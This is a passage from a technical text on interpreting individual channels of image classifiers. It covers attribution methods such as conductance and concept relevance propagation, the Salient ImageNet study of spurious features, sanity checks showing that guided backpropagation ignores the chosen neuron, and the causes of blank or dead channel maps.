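Conductance did better at choosing channels that characterise a whole class. In this test, small classifiers were trained on the selected channels to tell five classes apart. With five channels, average accuracy over four such tasks was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for activation times gradient. With twenty channels, the gap narrowed to 88 against 84. Conductance also identified small groups of channels that mattered jointly. Removing an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels was enough to change the network's prediction. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

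Conductance takes more computation than a single gradient but isn't always more accurate. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that were furthest from their baseline values, then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was about 256 for conductance and 255 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with their baseline values in one backward pass, had an error of 146 and ran over thirty times faster than conductance with ten steps.

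Activation alone performed poorly, which matters most for pictures of channels because top-activating images and feature maps show nothing else. Leino and colleagues found the same weakness in a different test. They kept the most influential units of a fully connected layer in VGG16, deleted the rest, and measured what share of one class's images the network still recognised. For "chainsaw", the full network recognised 14 per cent of the images, the network reduced to its most influential units recognised 71 per cent, and a network reduced to units chosen by activation recognised 21 per cent. Keeping the most influential 1 per cent of units could be enough to match the full network on a class, but when they chose units by activation, they had to keep at least half.

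### Pixels that matter to a class through one channel

One way to combine heatmaps of what drives a channel with scores for what it contributes is to choose channels by their scores and then picture each one separately. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) does this in an interactive display. It computes activation times gradient for a layer, sums the products over positions to rank the channels, and shows the top ones as synthesised images. Pointing at a channel lays its feature map over the photograph.

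The ranking in this display depends on the class, but the overlay doesn't. For the example channel, the overlay would be (3, 1, 0), which highlights position 2 as if it supported the class. Like any stretched feature map, the overlay also has low resolution and misplaced edges.

Concept relevance propagation makes the heatmap itself depend on both the class and the channel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score and pass relevance down layer by layer, as in ordinary relevance propagation. At the channel's layer, they set the relevance of every other channel to zero and let only the rest continue to the pixels. If z_ij is what input i adds to the weighted sum z_j of neuron j, and R_j is the relevance that has reached j, then the step at that layer is

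R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j if j belongs to the chosen channel, and 0 otherwise

In the example, the positions receive relevance 9, −1 and 0 from the class score. Position 1 has the value 4 − 1 = 3, so it passes 9 × 4/3 = 12 to pixel 1 and 9 × (−1/3) = −3 to pixel 2. Position 2 passes its −1 to pixel 2. The heatmap is (12, −4, 0, 0), which sums to the channel's contribution of 8. Ordinary relevance propagation from the sum of the feature map gave (4, 0, 0, 0), because pixel 2's effects on the two positions cancelled. Here, both effects lower the class score, because pixel 2 weakens the position that supports the class and strengthens the one that counts against it.

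Conductance can produce the same kind of heatmap if you omit the sum over pixels from the original formula, and Dhamdhere and colleagues pictured channels this way. It needs a backward pass for every step on the path, while concept relevance propagation takes about as long as one backward pass. But the results of concept relevance propagation depend on which rule the user chooses for each layer.

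These heatmaps can distinguish channels whose feature maps look alike. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels in VGG-16 that all responded to buttons and keys and had similar feature maps on the same photographs. For the class "remote control", the two channels associated with round buttons had positive relevance and one associated with keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel contributed little to either class but a lot to "typewriter keyboard".

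Achtibat and colleagues also choose example images by relevance instead of activation. Channel 361 of another VGG-16 was among those that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that activated these channels most suggested white strokes, while the images with the highest relevance suggested written characters. Channel 361 also helped the network recognise other classes whose training photographs carried similar watermarks, such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". But it responded to whiskers for "puma" and to the web for "spiderweb". Images chosen by relevance show how the network uses a channel for a particular class, so a name based on one class may not fit another.

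The watermark had high relevance, but it wasn't decisive. When Achtibat and colleagues set the most relevant channels to zero one after another, up to twenty in total, the network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe.

They also tested whether the method helps people notice such artefacts. Participants looked at explanations of two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. With concept relevance propagation, they were right in 89 per cent of cases where it had and 73 per cent where it hadn't. The figures were 75 and 53 per cent with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients they were 54 and 50 per cent, which is close to guessing, yet participants who saw these explanations were the most confident. Only the explanations from concept relevance propagation came with example images,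 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps.

### Salient ImageNet

The largest use of single feature maps for this purpose is the dataset *Salient ImageNet*. Singla and Feizi (2021) wanted to know when a classifier relies on things that merely accompany an object, such as the water around a duck. They call such features "spurious" and features that are always part of the object "core".

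They took the 2,048 channels in the last stage of a ResNet-50, each averaged over its positions. The network had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to mislead it. This tends to make pictures of its channels easier to interpret. For class i and channel j, the importance score is

(mean activation of j over images that the network assigns to i) × (weight from j to i)

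Singla and Feizi scored each channel by its activation times gradient, averaged over a class. They kept the five highest-scoring channels for each of 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and channel.

For each pair, five online workers saw the five images of the class that most activated the channel, each with the feature map laid over it, and versions of the images altered to activate the channel even more. They also saw a description of the class with three sample photographs. The workers decided whether the channel focused on the main object, on separate objects or on the background, and the majority answer determined the label. They judged 1,000 pairs core and 160 spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five channels were spurious.

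Each label applies to a channel paired with a class. In a later extension of the dataset, for example, one channel that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski".

Singla and Feizi then used the feature maps as masks. For each pair, they took the 65 training images of the class with the highest activations and added random noise z wherever the mask m was bright:

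x + σ(z ⊙ m), with σ = 0.25 in the main test

Singla and Feizi added noise to regions instead of blacking them out because black patches are rare in training images, and because a mild disturbance does less harm when a mask is inaccurate. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 per cent of the images of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core region lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, though, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks didn't distinguish between the two.

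This evidence concerns regions of the image more than channels, because the masks came from the adversarially trained network and the tested networks had their own channels. Each mask is also a stretched feature map, so it may miss part of what activates the channel or cover part of the object.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 pairs were spurious. They also asked workers whether the feature maps still highlighted the same thing across a larger set of images. The workers agreed that they did for 96 per cent of core pairs but only 87 per cent of spurious ones. Each check used images from a single class, so a channel like 1660 could pass the check for clocks and again for cauliflowers.

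They also found two faults in the original noise test. It measured the effects of core and spurious noise on different images, and its core and spurious masks often overlapped. They enlarged the core masks, treated everything outside them as spurious, and used the same images for both measurements. They also corrected for how well each network tolerates noise in general, using a score that is 0 if noise on the object and noise elsewhere do equal damage, and 1 if noise on the object does more damage by the largest possible margin. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. With the better masks, networks depended more on the object than on its surroundings, and the earlier finding of no difference was probably due in part to the overlap.

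Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that noise tests don't show whether a spurious feature can trigger the class without the object, which is when it does the most harm. They also looked at combinations of channels rather than single ones. For each class, they calculated every channel's contribution to the logit (its activation times its weight) for all training images, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most from image to image. This can pick out a feature that occurs in only some of the images. For example, about 15 per cent of the training photographs for "hummingbird" clearly show a bird feeder, and one of the combinations corresponds to the feeder.

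Two people inspected the ten most promising combinations for each class and agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then searched the web for real photographs that contained one of these features but not the class's object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Unlike noise, these photographs need no mask and look like ordinary images.

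They also intervened in the network. If s_l is the contribution of a spurious combination l to the logit S, measured from the class average, the corrected logit is

S − Σ max(s_l, 0), summed over the spurious combinations l

The correction removes a combination's contribution only when that contribution supports the class. It made the classifiers depend less on the spurious features, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images.

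## Whether the heatmap depends on the channel chosen

If a heatmap explains one neuron's response, it should change when a different neuron in the same layer is chosen. A heatmap can fail this test and still look convincing, because researchers usually make heatmaps for a channel using the images that activate it most. If the channel responds to dog faces, those images contain dog faces, so a method that outlines the main object in any photograph will seem to have found what the channel responds to.

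### Three ways back through a ReLU

Two methods are especially prone to this fault. Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet to picture channels, and Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation in 2014. Like the plain gradient, both send a signal backward from the chosen neuron and multiply it by the network's weights at each convolution. The methods differ in how they treat ReLU. Let y be the ReLU's input during the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layer above:

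- the plain gradient passes R on where y > 0;
- DeconvNet passes R on where R > 0;
- guided backpropagation passes R on where y > 0 and R > 0.

Everywhere else, the signal becomes 0.

In the four-pixel example, the ReLU inputs were 3, 1 and −3. Suppose two neurons in the next layer take the resulting feature map as input. Neuron A has weights 3, −1 and 2, and neuron B has weights 1, −2 and 2. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of their heatmaps, which is 1 if they show the same pattern, even at different brightnesses, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

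| Method | Map for neuron A | Map for neuron B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, −4, 1, 0) | (1, −3, 2, 0) | 0.89 |
| DeconvNet | (3, −3, 2, −2) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | 0.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, −3, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 |

Guided backpropagation gives both neurons the same picture. Position 2 counts against B much more than against A, but the method discards all negative signals. DeconvNet highlights pixel 4, although a small change to that pixel would affect neither neuron. The plain gradients are correct and differ between the neurons, but they are still similar because both pass through the same two active positions.

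The neurons also share the max-pooling switches, which record the position of the largest value in each block. The software saves them because the backward pass sends each block's signal to that position. For the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, it also saves a mask showing which ReLU inputs were positive. The switches and masks depend on the image and stay the same whichever neuron one chooses.

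### Swapping the neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the choice of neuron matters in AlexNet. They passed a photograph through the network, kept the masks and switches fixed, and sent back a signal from the most active neuron, from another neuron picked at random, or from a random non-negative mixture of all the neurons. They did this for pool5, the last pooling layer, and for fc8, the final layer, which has one neuron per class. With each of the three methods, the pictures barely changed from one signal to another, especially for fc8.

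The pool5 pictures covered a smaller area than the fc8 pictures because they were confined to the neuron's receptive field. A network with random weights produced the same effect, so the smaller area is not evidence that the methods had located something.

To find out how much of the image the masks and switches carry, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained other networks to reconstruct the photograph from a network's output and the masks, the switches, or both. The error with both was 46 per cent lower than with masks alone and 15 per cent lower than with switches alone. Masks and switches record where responses occurred and which were positive, but not how strongly any neuron responded, and this is enough to preserve outlines. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare it to describing an image as a sum of waves, where randomising the strength of every wave but keeping its position leaves the edges of objects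 visible.

These heatmaps can still be useful for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them as the starting point for a segmentation program, which they tested on 4,276 photographs with known object outlines. The program labelled 82.8 per cent of pixels correctly with plain gradients, 82.3 per cent with their version of guided backpropagation and 75.9 per cent with DeconvNet. Using the same blurred blob for every photograph gave 79.0 per cent. The plain gradient therefore contains information about the object in the photograph, but the object would also stand out in a heatmap for a different neuron.

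### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image in a simple network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer with many filters, followed by a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero.

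Consider one image patch y. If wᵢ is the i-th filter and Vᵢ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the chosen class score, then guided backpropagation draws

Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · [wᵢ · y > 0], summed over filters i

at that patch, where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the ReLU mask, and it keeps only the filters that resemble the patch more than its negative. In every direction other than that of y, these filters are positive as often as negative, so with many filters they cancel. What remains on average is

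E[w · [w · y > 0]] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector. Each patch therefore produces a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. The weights Vᵢ affect only the overall brightness, which is why it makes no difference which class one chooses. The division by ‖y‖ means that the recovery is accurate only if all patches have about the same length. Otherwise, faint patches come out too strong.

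The same calculation gives noise for the plain gradient, because the gradient uses Vᵢ instead of max(Vᵢ, 0) and the Vᵢ average to zero. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network because it has no mask, so the filters themselves average to zero. Adding max pooling changes the DeconvNet result, because the switches mostly select positions with positive responses, which has the same effect as the mask. DeconvNet then recovers the image too, with some texture-like artefacts.

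The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments on 64 × 64 images, 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer of 70,000 neurons. Small filters therefore partly explain why guided backpropagation produces such clear pictures.

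In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the filters aren't random. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more of the background, leaving a clean outline of the main object. To find where this outline comes from, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to the start of its fifth group of convolutional layers and left all later layers random. The guided map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network.

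*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extended the theorem to random weights from any distribution that favours no direction. It also covered other methods that filter out negative signals, including the form of relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. In VGG-16, weights drawn evenly from a ring recovered the image about as well as weights from a bell curve. Weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 did much worse, and these favour some directions.

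### Whether the plain gradient changes

Nie and colleagues also measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the trained VGG-16's maps for two randomly chosen classes, for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They then altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

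This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who report that the plain gradient, too, depends very weakly on the class neuron. Nie and colleagues, however, cite them as having observed a class-sensitive gradient.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the pictures were compared. A plain gradient map looks like a cloud of speckles. The masks and switches largely determine where the cloud lies, while the chosen neuron affects the sign and strength of each speckle. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the pictures by eye, and two clouds in the same place can easily look alike, but a pixel-by-pixel distance is large whenever the speckles differ. However, Nie and colleagues also saw clear changes by eye, so the difference between AlexNet and VGG-16 may matter as well. The choice of layer doesn't explain the disagreement, because the neurons in AlexNet's fc8 are class scores, like those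 that Nie and colleagues swapped.

A third comparison supports this reading. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical. One group of methods, including guided backpropagation, scored very close to 1. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so their maps changed with the class but still had much in common.

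### Randomising the weights

Another way to test a heatmap is to change the network instead of the neuron. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as its weights are replaced. They also randomised single layers on their own, and trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels.

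The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation failed, even in a network that estimates children's age from X-rays of their bones, where its maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the network was trained or had entirely random weights. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. But they confirmed the main finding in their own tests, where the guided maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

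For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. A bird in a photograph was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high for absolute values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when the signs were included. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible even if the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying images by random numbers, which left the shapes visible.

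Sixt and colleagues found that many forms of relevance propagation fail as well, for a different reason. If a rule passes back only positive contributions, each step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices turns almost any starting signal into the same pattern, so the choice of starting signal affects only the map's brightness. In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical.

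They also tested this inside the network by replacing the signal at a chosen layer with two different random signals and comparing the results further down. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. DeepLIFT was an exception because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When a safer rule was used only in the fully connected layers, as some practitioners do, the class affected which broad regions were bright but not the details within them. A relevance map for a single channel has the same weakness if it uses positive-only rules below that channel. The choice of channel may affect the map's broad location but not its fine detail.

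### What a failed or passed test means

The randomisation tests also have faults. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that when maps are compared using SSIM, a map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score because it has nothing in common with any other map. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise. Binder and colleagues accept the tests as a check of whether randomisation has any effect, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

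They also showed that a good map should not change completely. When they randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, the relevance maps for a photograph that included a lake still gave the water little weight. The water already had little weight in a map of the summed activations at layer 12. If the lower layers don't respond to the water, no neuron above them can depend on it. By the same reasoning, maps for two neurons in one layer should have something in common, because both neurons depend on the same layers below.

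The test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and networks trained to label different objects in them. It found that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the modified tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradient's backward rule unmodified responded to randomised weights.

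Binder and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation also beats the plain gradient in a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures how much the class score falls. This shows that the highlighted pixels matter to the network, but not that they matter to one particular neuron. Zheng and colleagues explain that these pixels feed many active neurons, so removing them disrupts almost any output.

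Binder and colleagues think the maps survive randomisation because strongly active channels tend to keep contributing strongly even if the weights above them are random. Zheng and colleagues disagree. They tested this explanation in VGG-16 by starting guided backpropagation and two other modified methods from either the most active 10 per cent of a layer's neurons or the least active 10 per cent of its nonzero neurons, then measuring how closely each map resembled the input image. The resemblance differed between the two sets of neurons in the lower layers, but not in the higher ones. This weakens the explanation based on strong activations. It also suggests that a modified method's heatmap depends little on the choice of starting neurons in a higher layer, although two maps can resemble the image equally closely without being identical.

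Zheng and colleagues also found that the maps from these methods lost much of their content when most of the weights in the upper layers were removed instead of randomised. The maps therefore depend on there being many connections in those layers, but hardly depend on the learned values of the weights.

Recent work still uses randomisation mainly to check explanations of a network's final output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer and compared the maps using two kinds of correlation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists failed sanity checks as a typical problem of modified backward rules, with guided backpropagation as the example. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applies a similar idea to internal neurons, but uses text prompts and makes no heatmaps. Under its method, a neuron can be read as a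 concept only after two tests show that the result differs from what the arithmetic or the sampling alone would produce. Seven more checks describe how much the reading depends on details such as the number and length of the prompts.

### A check to run on a channel's heatmap

For a convolutional network, the following procedure combines the two kinds of test:

1. Choose about twenty images on which several units of the layer are active. If the units are single neurons, compare neurons at the same position, since neurons at different positions have different receptive fields. If they are whole channels, reduce each feature map to a number in the same way.
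2. On each image, make a heatmap for the unit of interest, for at least ten other active units in the layer, and for a random mixture of units with no negative weights.
3. Randomise the network's weights, starting with the unit's own layer and working down towards the image. Randomising the layers above would have no effect, because the unit's activation doesn't depend on them. Use several random draws, and leave out any in which the unit is zero.
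4. Add slight noise to each image and make the original unit's heatmap again. This shows how similar the unit's map is to itself when little has changed.
5. Compare all the maps with the original using SSIM and rank correlation, both with and without signs. Use only pixels inside the receptive field, because the zeros outside it would make any two maps look more alike.

If the maps for other units are as similar to the original as the repeats from step 4 are, the heatmap reflects the image or the layer and gives little information about the unit. If the correlation falls only when signs are included, the highlighted region is common to the layer, and only the signs are specific to the unit. If the repeats from step 4 also correlate poorly with the original, the method is too noisy for the swap to be informative.

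A heatmap that changes with the chosen unit may still highlight the wrong pixels. One way to check is to cover the highlighted region and see whether the chosen unit's activation falls by a larger share than the other units' activations.

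## What a blank channel picture means

The checks above need a unit that is active on the image, and many units aren't. In a deep layer, most of a feature map is often black, and a saliency map made from it can be empty too. A blank picture has several possible causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the channel does nothing or that the image contains nothing relevant to it.

### Telling the causes apart

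The channel with the filter (1, −1) and a ReLU gives the same blank map, (0, 0, 0), for three different images. On a black image, (0, 0, 0, 0), every pixel contributes 0 to the weighted sums. On an evenly bright image, (4, 4, 4, 4), every weighted sum is 4 − 4 = 0 because the positive and negative contributions cancel. On an image that gets brighter from left to right, (0, 1, 3, 4), the sums are −1, −2 and −1, and ReLU turns them all into 0.

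For the third image, the saliency map is also blank, because no tiny change to a pixel can raise a sum above zero. Taking the gradient of the values before ReLU fixes this. The gradient of the second sum is (0, 1, −1, 0), so brightening pixel 2 or darkening pixel 3 would bring the channel closer to responding.

| Possible cause | What to look at | Finding that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour scale hides the values | Smallest and largest number in the map | Numbers other than zero |
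| Channel is dead | Largest activation over a whole dataset | Zero on every image |
| Channel is silent on this image | Largest activation over a whole dataset | Above zero on other images |
| ReLU cut off a negative value | Weighted sum before ReLU | Below zero |
| Excitation and inhibition cancel | Positive and negative contributions, added up separately | Both large |
| Response is saturated or constant | Activation next to its gradient | High activation, gradient near zero |

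Several of these can be true at once. A ReLU channel that is silent on one image usually has negative sums there, for example.

The colour scale is the easiest cause to rule out. Plotting software often stretches each map so that its largest value is white, and a single cell at 100 then makes cells at 5 look black. If the software also draws negative values as black, a map full of −3s looks like a map of zeros. Scaling each image separately can also make a nearly blank map look active, since a map that never exceeds 0.001 looks as bright as one that reaches 100. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, use one scale for all images, so their heatmaps correctly highlight nothing for patches of uniform colour.

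A blank saliency map can also come from a highly active channel whose response has saturated, such as a sigmoid channel with an output close to 1. ReLU has no upper limit, but a ReLU channel with tiny weights and a large bias gives nearly the same high value for every image, so its map is also blank. Integrated gradients can distinguish a saturated response from a constant one. If the attributions have a large sum, the response depends on the image but has levelled off, whereas a sum near zero for several baselines means the response is probably constant.

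Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNeXt V2*, trained a convolutional network to fill in hidden parts of images and then looked at pictures of 64 channels at a time. They saw both kinds of failure, with "many dead or saturated feature maps", mainly in the layers that expand the number of channels. Since pictures alone could mislead, they also compared the channels' maps on 1,000 images and found that many were nearly the same. They then added a step that rescales each channel according to its strength relative to the others. After further training on ImageNet, accuracy was 84.6 per cent with this step and 83.7 per cent without it.

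### How many channels are dead or mostly silent

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, measured silence by the average percentage of zeros (APoZ). For channel k, with N images and M positions in each feature map, it is

APoZ_k = (number of zeros in all maps of channel k) / (N · M)

When VGG-16 was run on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, an average of 47 per cent of activations were zero in the first convolutional layer, 70 per cent in the seventh and 93 per cent in the last. Each map in the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so on average only about 13 of its 196 cells are nonzero. Across the network, 631 channels and fully connected units (the paper calls both "neurons") were zero more than 90 per cent of the time.

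A channel can have a high APoZ even if none of its maps are blank. If exactly one of its 196 cells is active on every image, its APoZ is 99.5 per cent. A channel that is active across its whole map on one image in 196, and blank on the rest, has the same APoZ.

Hu and colleagues expected mostly silent units to contribute very little. When they removed the most silent ones from the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, accuracy fell from 68.4 to 64.1 per cent, so these units had been contributing. Retraining the smaller network raised accuracy to 71.2 per cent, so the units were not necessary.

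The number of dead channels depends heavily on how the network was trained. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted a channel as inactive if its largest absolute activation stayed below 10⁻¹² on the entire training set. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the optimiser Adam and L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, about 70 per cent of the channels were inactive. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the network reached a similar accuracy and had no inactive channels. With Adam, 47 per cent of channels were inactive on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and at most 0.2 per cent were inactive on ImageNet.

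Mehta and colleagues think that regularisation kills channels that respond to few images. A channel gets a training signal only from images on which its ReLU output is above zero, but regularisation pulls it towards zero all the time. A channel that rarely responds may therefore shrink until it never does. If they are right, the channels that die are often specialised ones. Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative value, barely helped, lowering the CIFAR-100 figure from 47 to 41 per cent.

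The numbers also vary between networks trained on ImageNet. In VGG-16, Mehta and colleagues could remove 292 of 4,224 channels with almost no change in the error. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, found 13 channels in the first pooling layer of ResNet34 that were zero on every validation image. *CRAFT* (2023) reports no inactive filters in the first layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, but this is based on pictures of the weights, and a filter with a clear pattern can still be dead if the constant added to its sum is negative enough.

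Normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, also affects how strongly channels respond. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) compares two versions of ResNet-50. In the version that normalises groups of channels within each image, a few strong channels can push the others below zero. In that version, 75.6 per cent of the final features had a mean absolute value under 0.1, but only 0.9 per cent were under 0.01, so most of these features were faint rather than dead. The version that normalises each channel across many images had none under either threshold.

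In some small networks, many units are silent without obvious harm. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes agents that played Pong at expert level with only 3 to 8 live units out of 64. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), the share of dead units in one layer of a CIFAR-100 classifier rose from 20 to 56 per cent late in training. But across the paper's four datasets, 51 to 79 per cent of the layer's units were silent for some classes and active for others. Someone who looked at images of only one class could have mistaken such a unit for a dead one.

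### Why transformers are rarely blank

Vision transformers trained with ReLU also produce mostly zeros in their feed-forward hidden layers. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual smooth activation function in ViT-B/16 with ReLU so that they could count zeros. The change hardly affected accuracy. After training, only 6.3 per cent of the values in these layers were above zero, compared with about half in an untrained network. They also checked one layer of a language model on 409,600 tokens and found that 93.5 per cent of its neurons were active on less than a tenth of the tokens, but none was dead.

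Standard vision transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a normally distributed number is below x. It turns −1 into about −0.16 and −3 into about −0.004, so a negative input leaves a small trace instead of an exact zero. *Transforming Rank* (2026) explains that GELU and the similar function SiLU also rescale the gradient at each unit, while ReLU drops it at some of them. For inputs below about −0.75, however, GELU's slope is negative, so the pixels that a saliency map shows as raising the unit's output do so by pushing its input further down, away from a strong response.

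Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, compared how often GELU and ReLU output zero. In MaxViT-Tiny, a vision transformer that also uses convolutions, 70.5 per cent of the inputs to GELU were negative, but only 1.5 per cent of the outputs counted as zero. After they replaced GELU with ReLU and trained briefly, 74 per cent of the outputs were zero, and accuracy fell only from 70.3 to 70.15 per cent. The same change to a ResNet raised the share of zeros from 8 to 58 per cent and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A GELU network can therefore be as inactive as a ReLU network without having any maps that are exactly zero everywhere, and whether its maps look blank depends on the colour scale.

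The shorter lists of 768 numbers that pass from block to block have no such function applied to them at the end. Each is a running total of what the blocks have added, so its entries can be positive or negative, and zero has no special status. Negative values can carry the information, as in one agent's network, where they mark places. A picture that shows only positive values would leave them out.

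### Strong excitation and inhibition that cancel

Hamblin and colleagues studied images like the evenly bright one above, where a unit's response is near zero because large contributions cancel. They call these maximally tense images. To find them, they applied activation times gradient to the layer just before the unit. If a is the unit's value before ReLU and Aᵢ are the activations in the preceding layer, the excitation and inhibition are

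E⁺ = Σ max(Aᵢ · ∂a/∂Aᵢ, 0)

E⁻ = Σ max(−Aᵢ · ∂a/∂Aᵢ, 0)

and a is approximately E⁺ − E⁻. For the evenly bright image, with pixels in place of the preceding layer, each position has E⁺ = 4 and E⁻ = 4. For the black image, both are 0.

These numbers are meaningful only if the approximation holds. Hamblin and colleagues tested it on class scores and found that the summed contributions tracked the score almost perfectly through most layers. The match was much worse when they carried the calculation back to the pixels or through batch normalisation. The method is therefore less reliable in networks such as ResNet-50, which use batch normalisation throughout.

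From images that left a unit just below zero, they selected the ten with the largest total of excitation and inhibition. One example was a GoogLeNet unit that detects curves of a particular orientation. On some images, excitation and inhibition came from different places, such as a curve with the right orientation in one spot and an opposing curve in another. On others, both came from the same spot through different channels of the preceding layer, so a heatmap showed one region as the source of both. For these, they synthesised two images, one following the positive contributions and one following the negative. In a test on 100 units across five layers, the images that followed positive contributions excited the units, and those that followed negative contributions inhibited them.

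Hamblin and colleagues object to the simpler approach of studying inhibition through the images with the most negative values. They argue that ReLU turns these values into zero, so how negative they are makes no difference to the rest of the network, and that inhibition matters when something else would otherwise have switched the unit on. People also find the most inhibiting images hard to interpret. In an experiment, 48 participants each saw six images that strongly excited a feature, then tried to pick its most exciting and most inhibiting images from nine new ones. They could pick the exciting image in early, middle and late layers, but were significantly worse at picking the inhibiting one in the middle and late layers than in the first.

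Tension doesn't prove that an image contains anything relevant to the unit. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has channels by overlapping them, and inhibition may cancel the resulting interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which takes twelve hidden units to do exactly. With fewer units, inputs that had nothing to do with an output both excited and inhibited it. In GoogLeNet's deeper layers, the same images tended to have large contributions to many units. Some pictures of a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units sampled. So in a deep layer, large E⁺ and E⁻ show that a near-zero response comes from strong excitation and inhibition cancelling out, but much of both may be interference.

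### Whether a silent channel can inform later layers

A silent channel can carry information, even though a zero adds nothing to the next layer's weighted sums. If a later unit has a negative weight on the channel, the unit can respond only when the channel is quiet enough. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. The score for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight on one that responds to green. When there was no green, the green channel was blank, so nothing was subtracted from the score and it was high.

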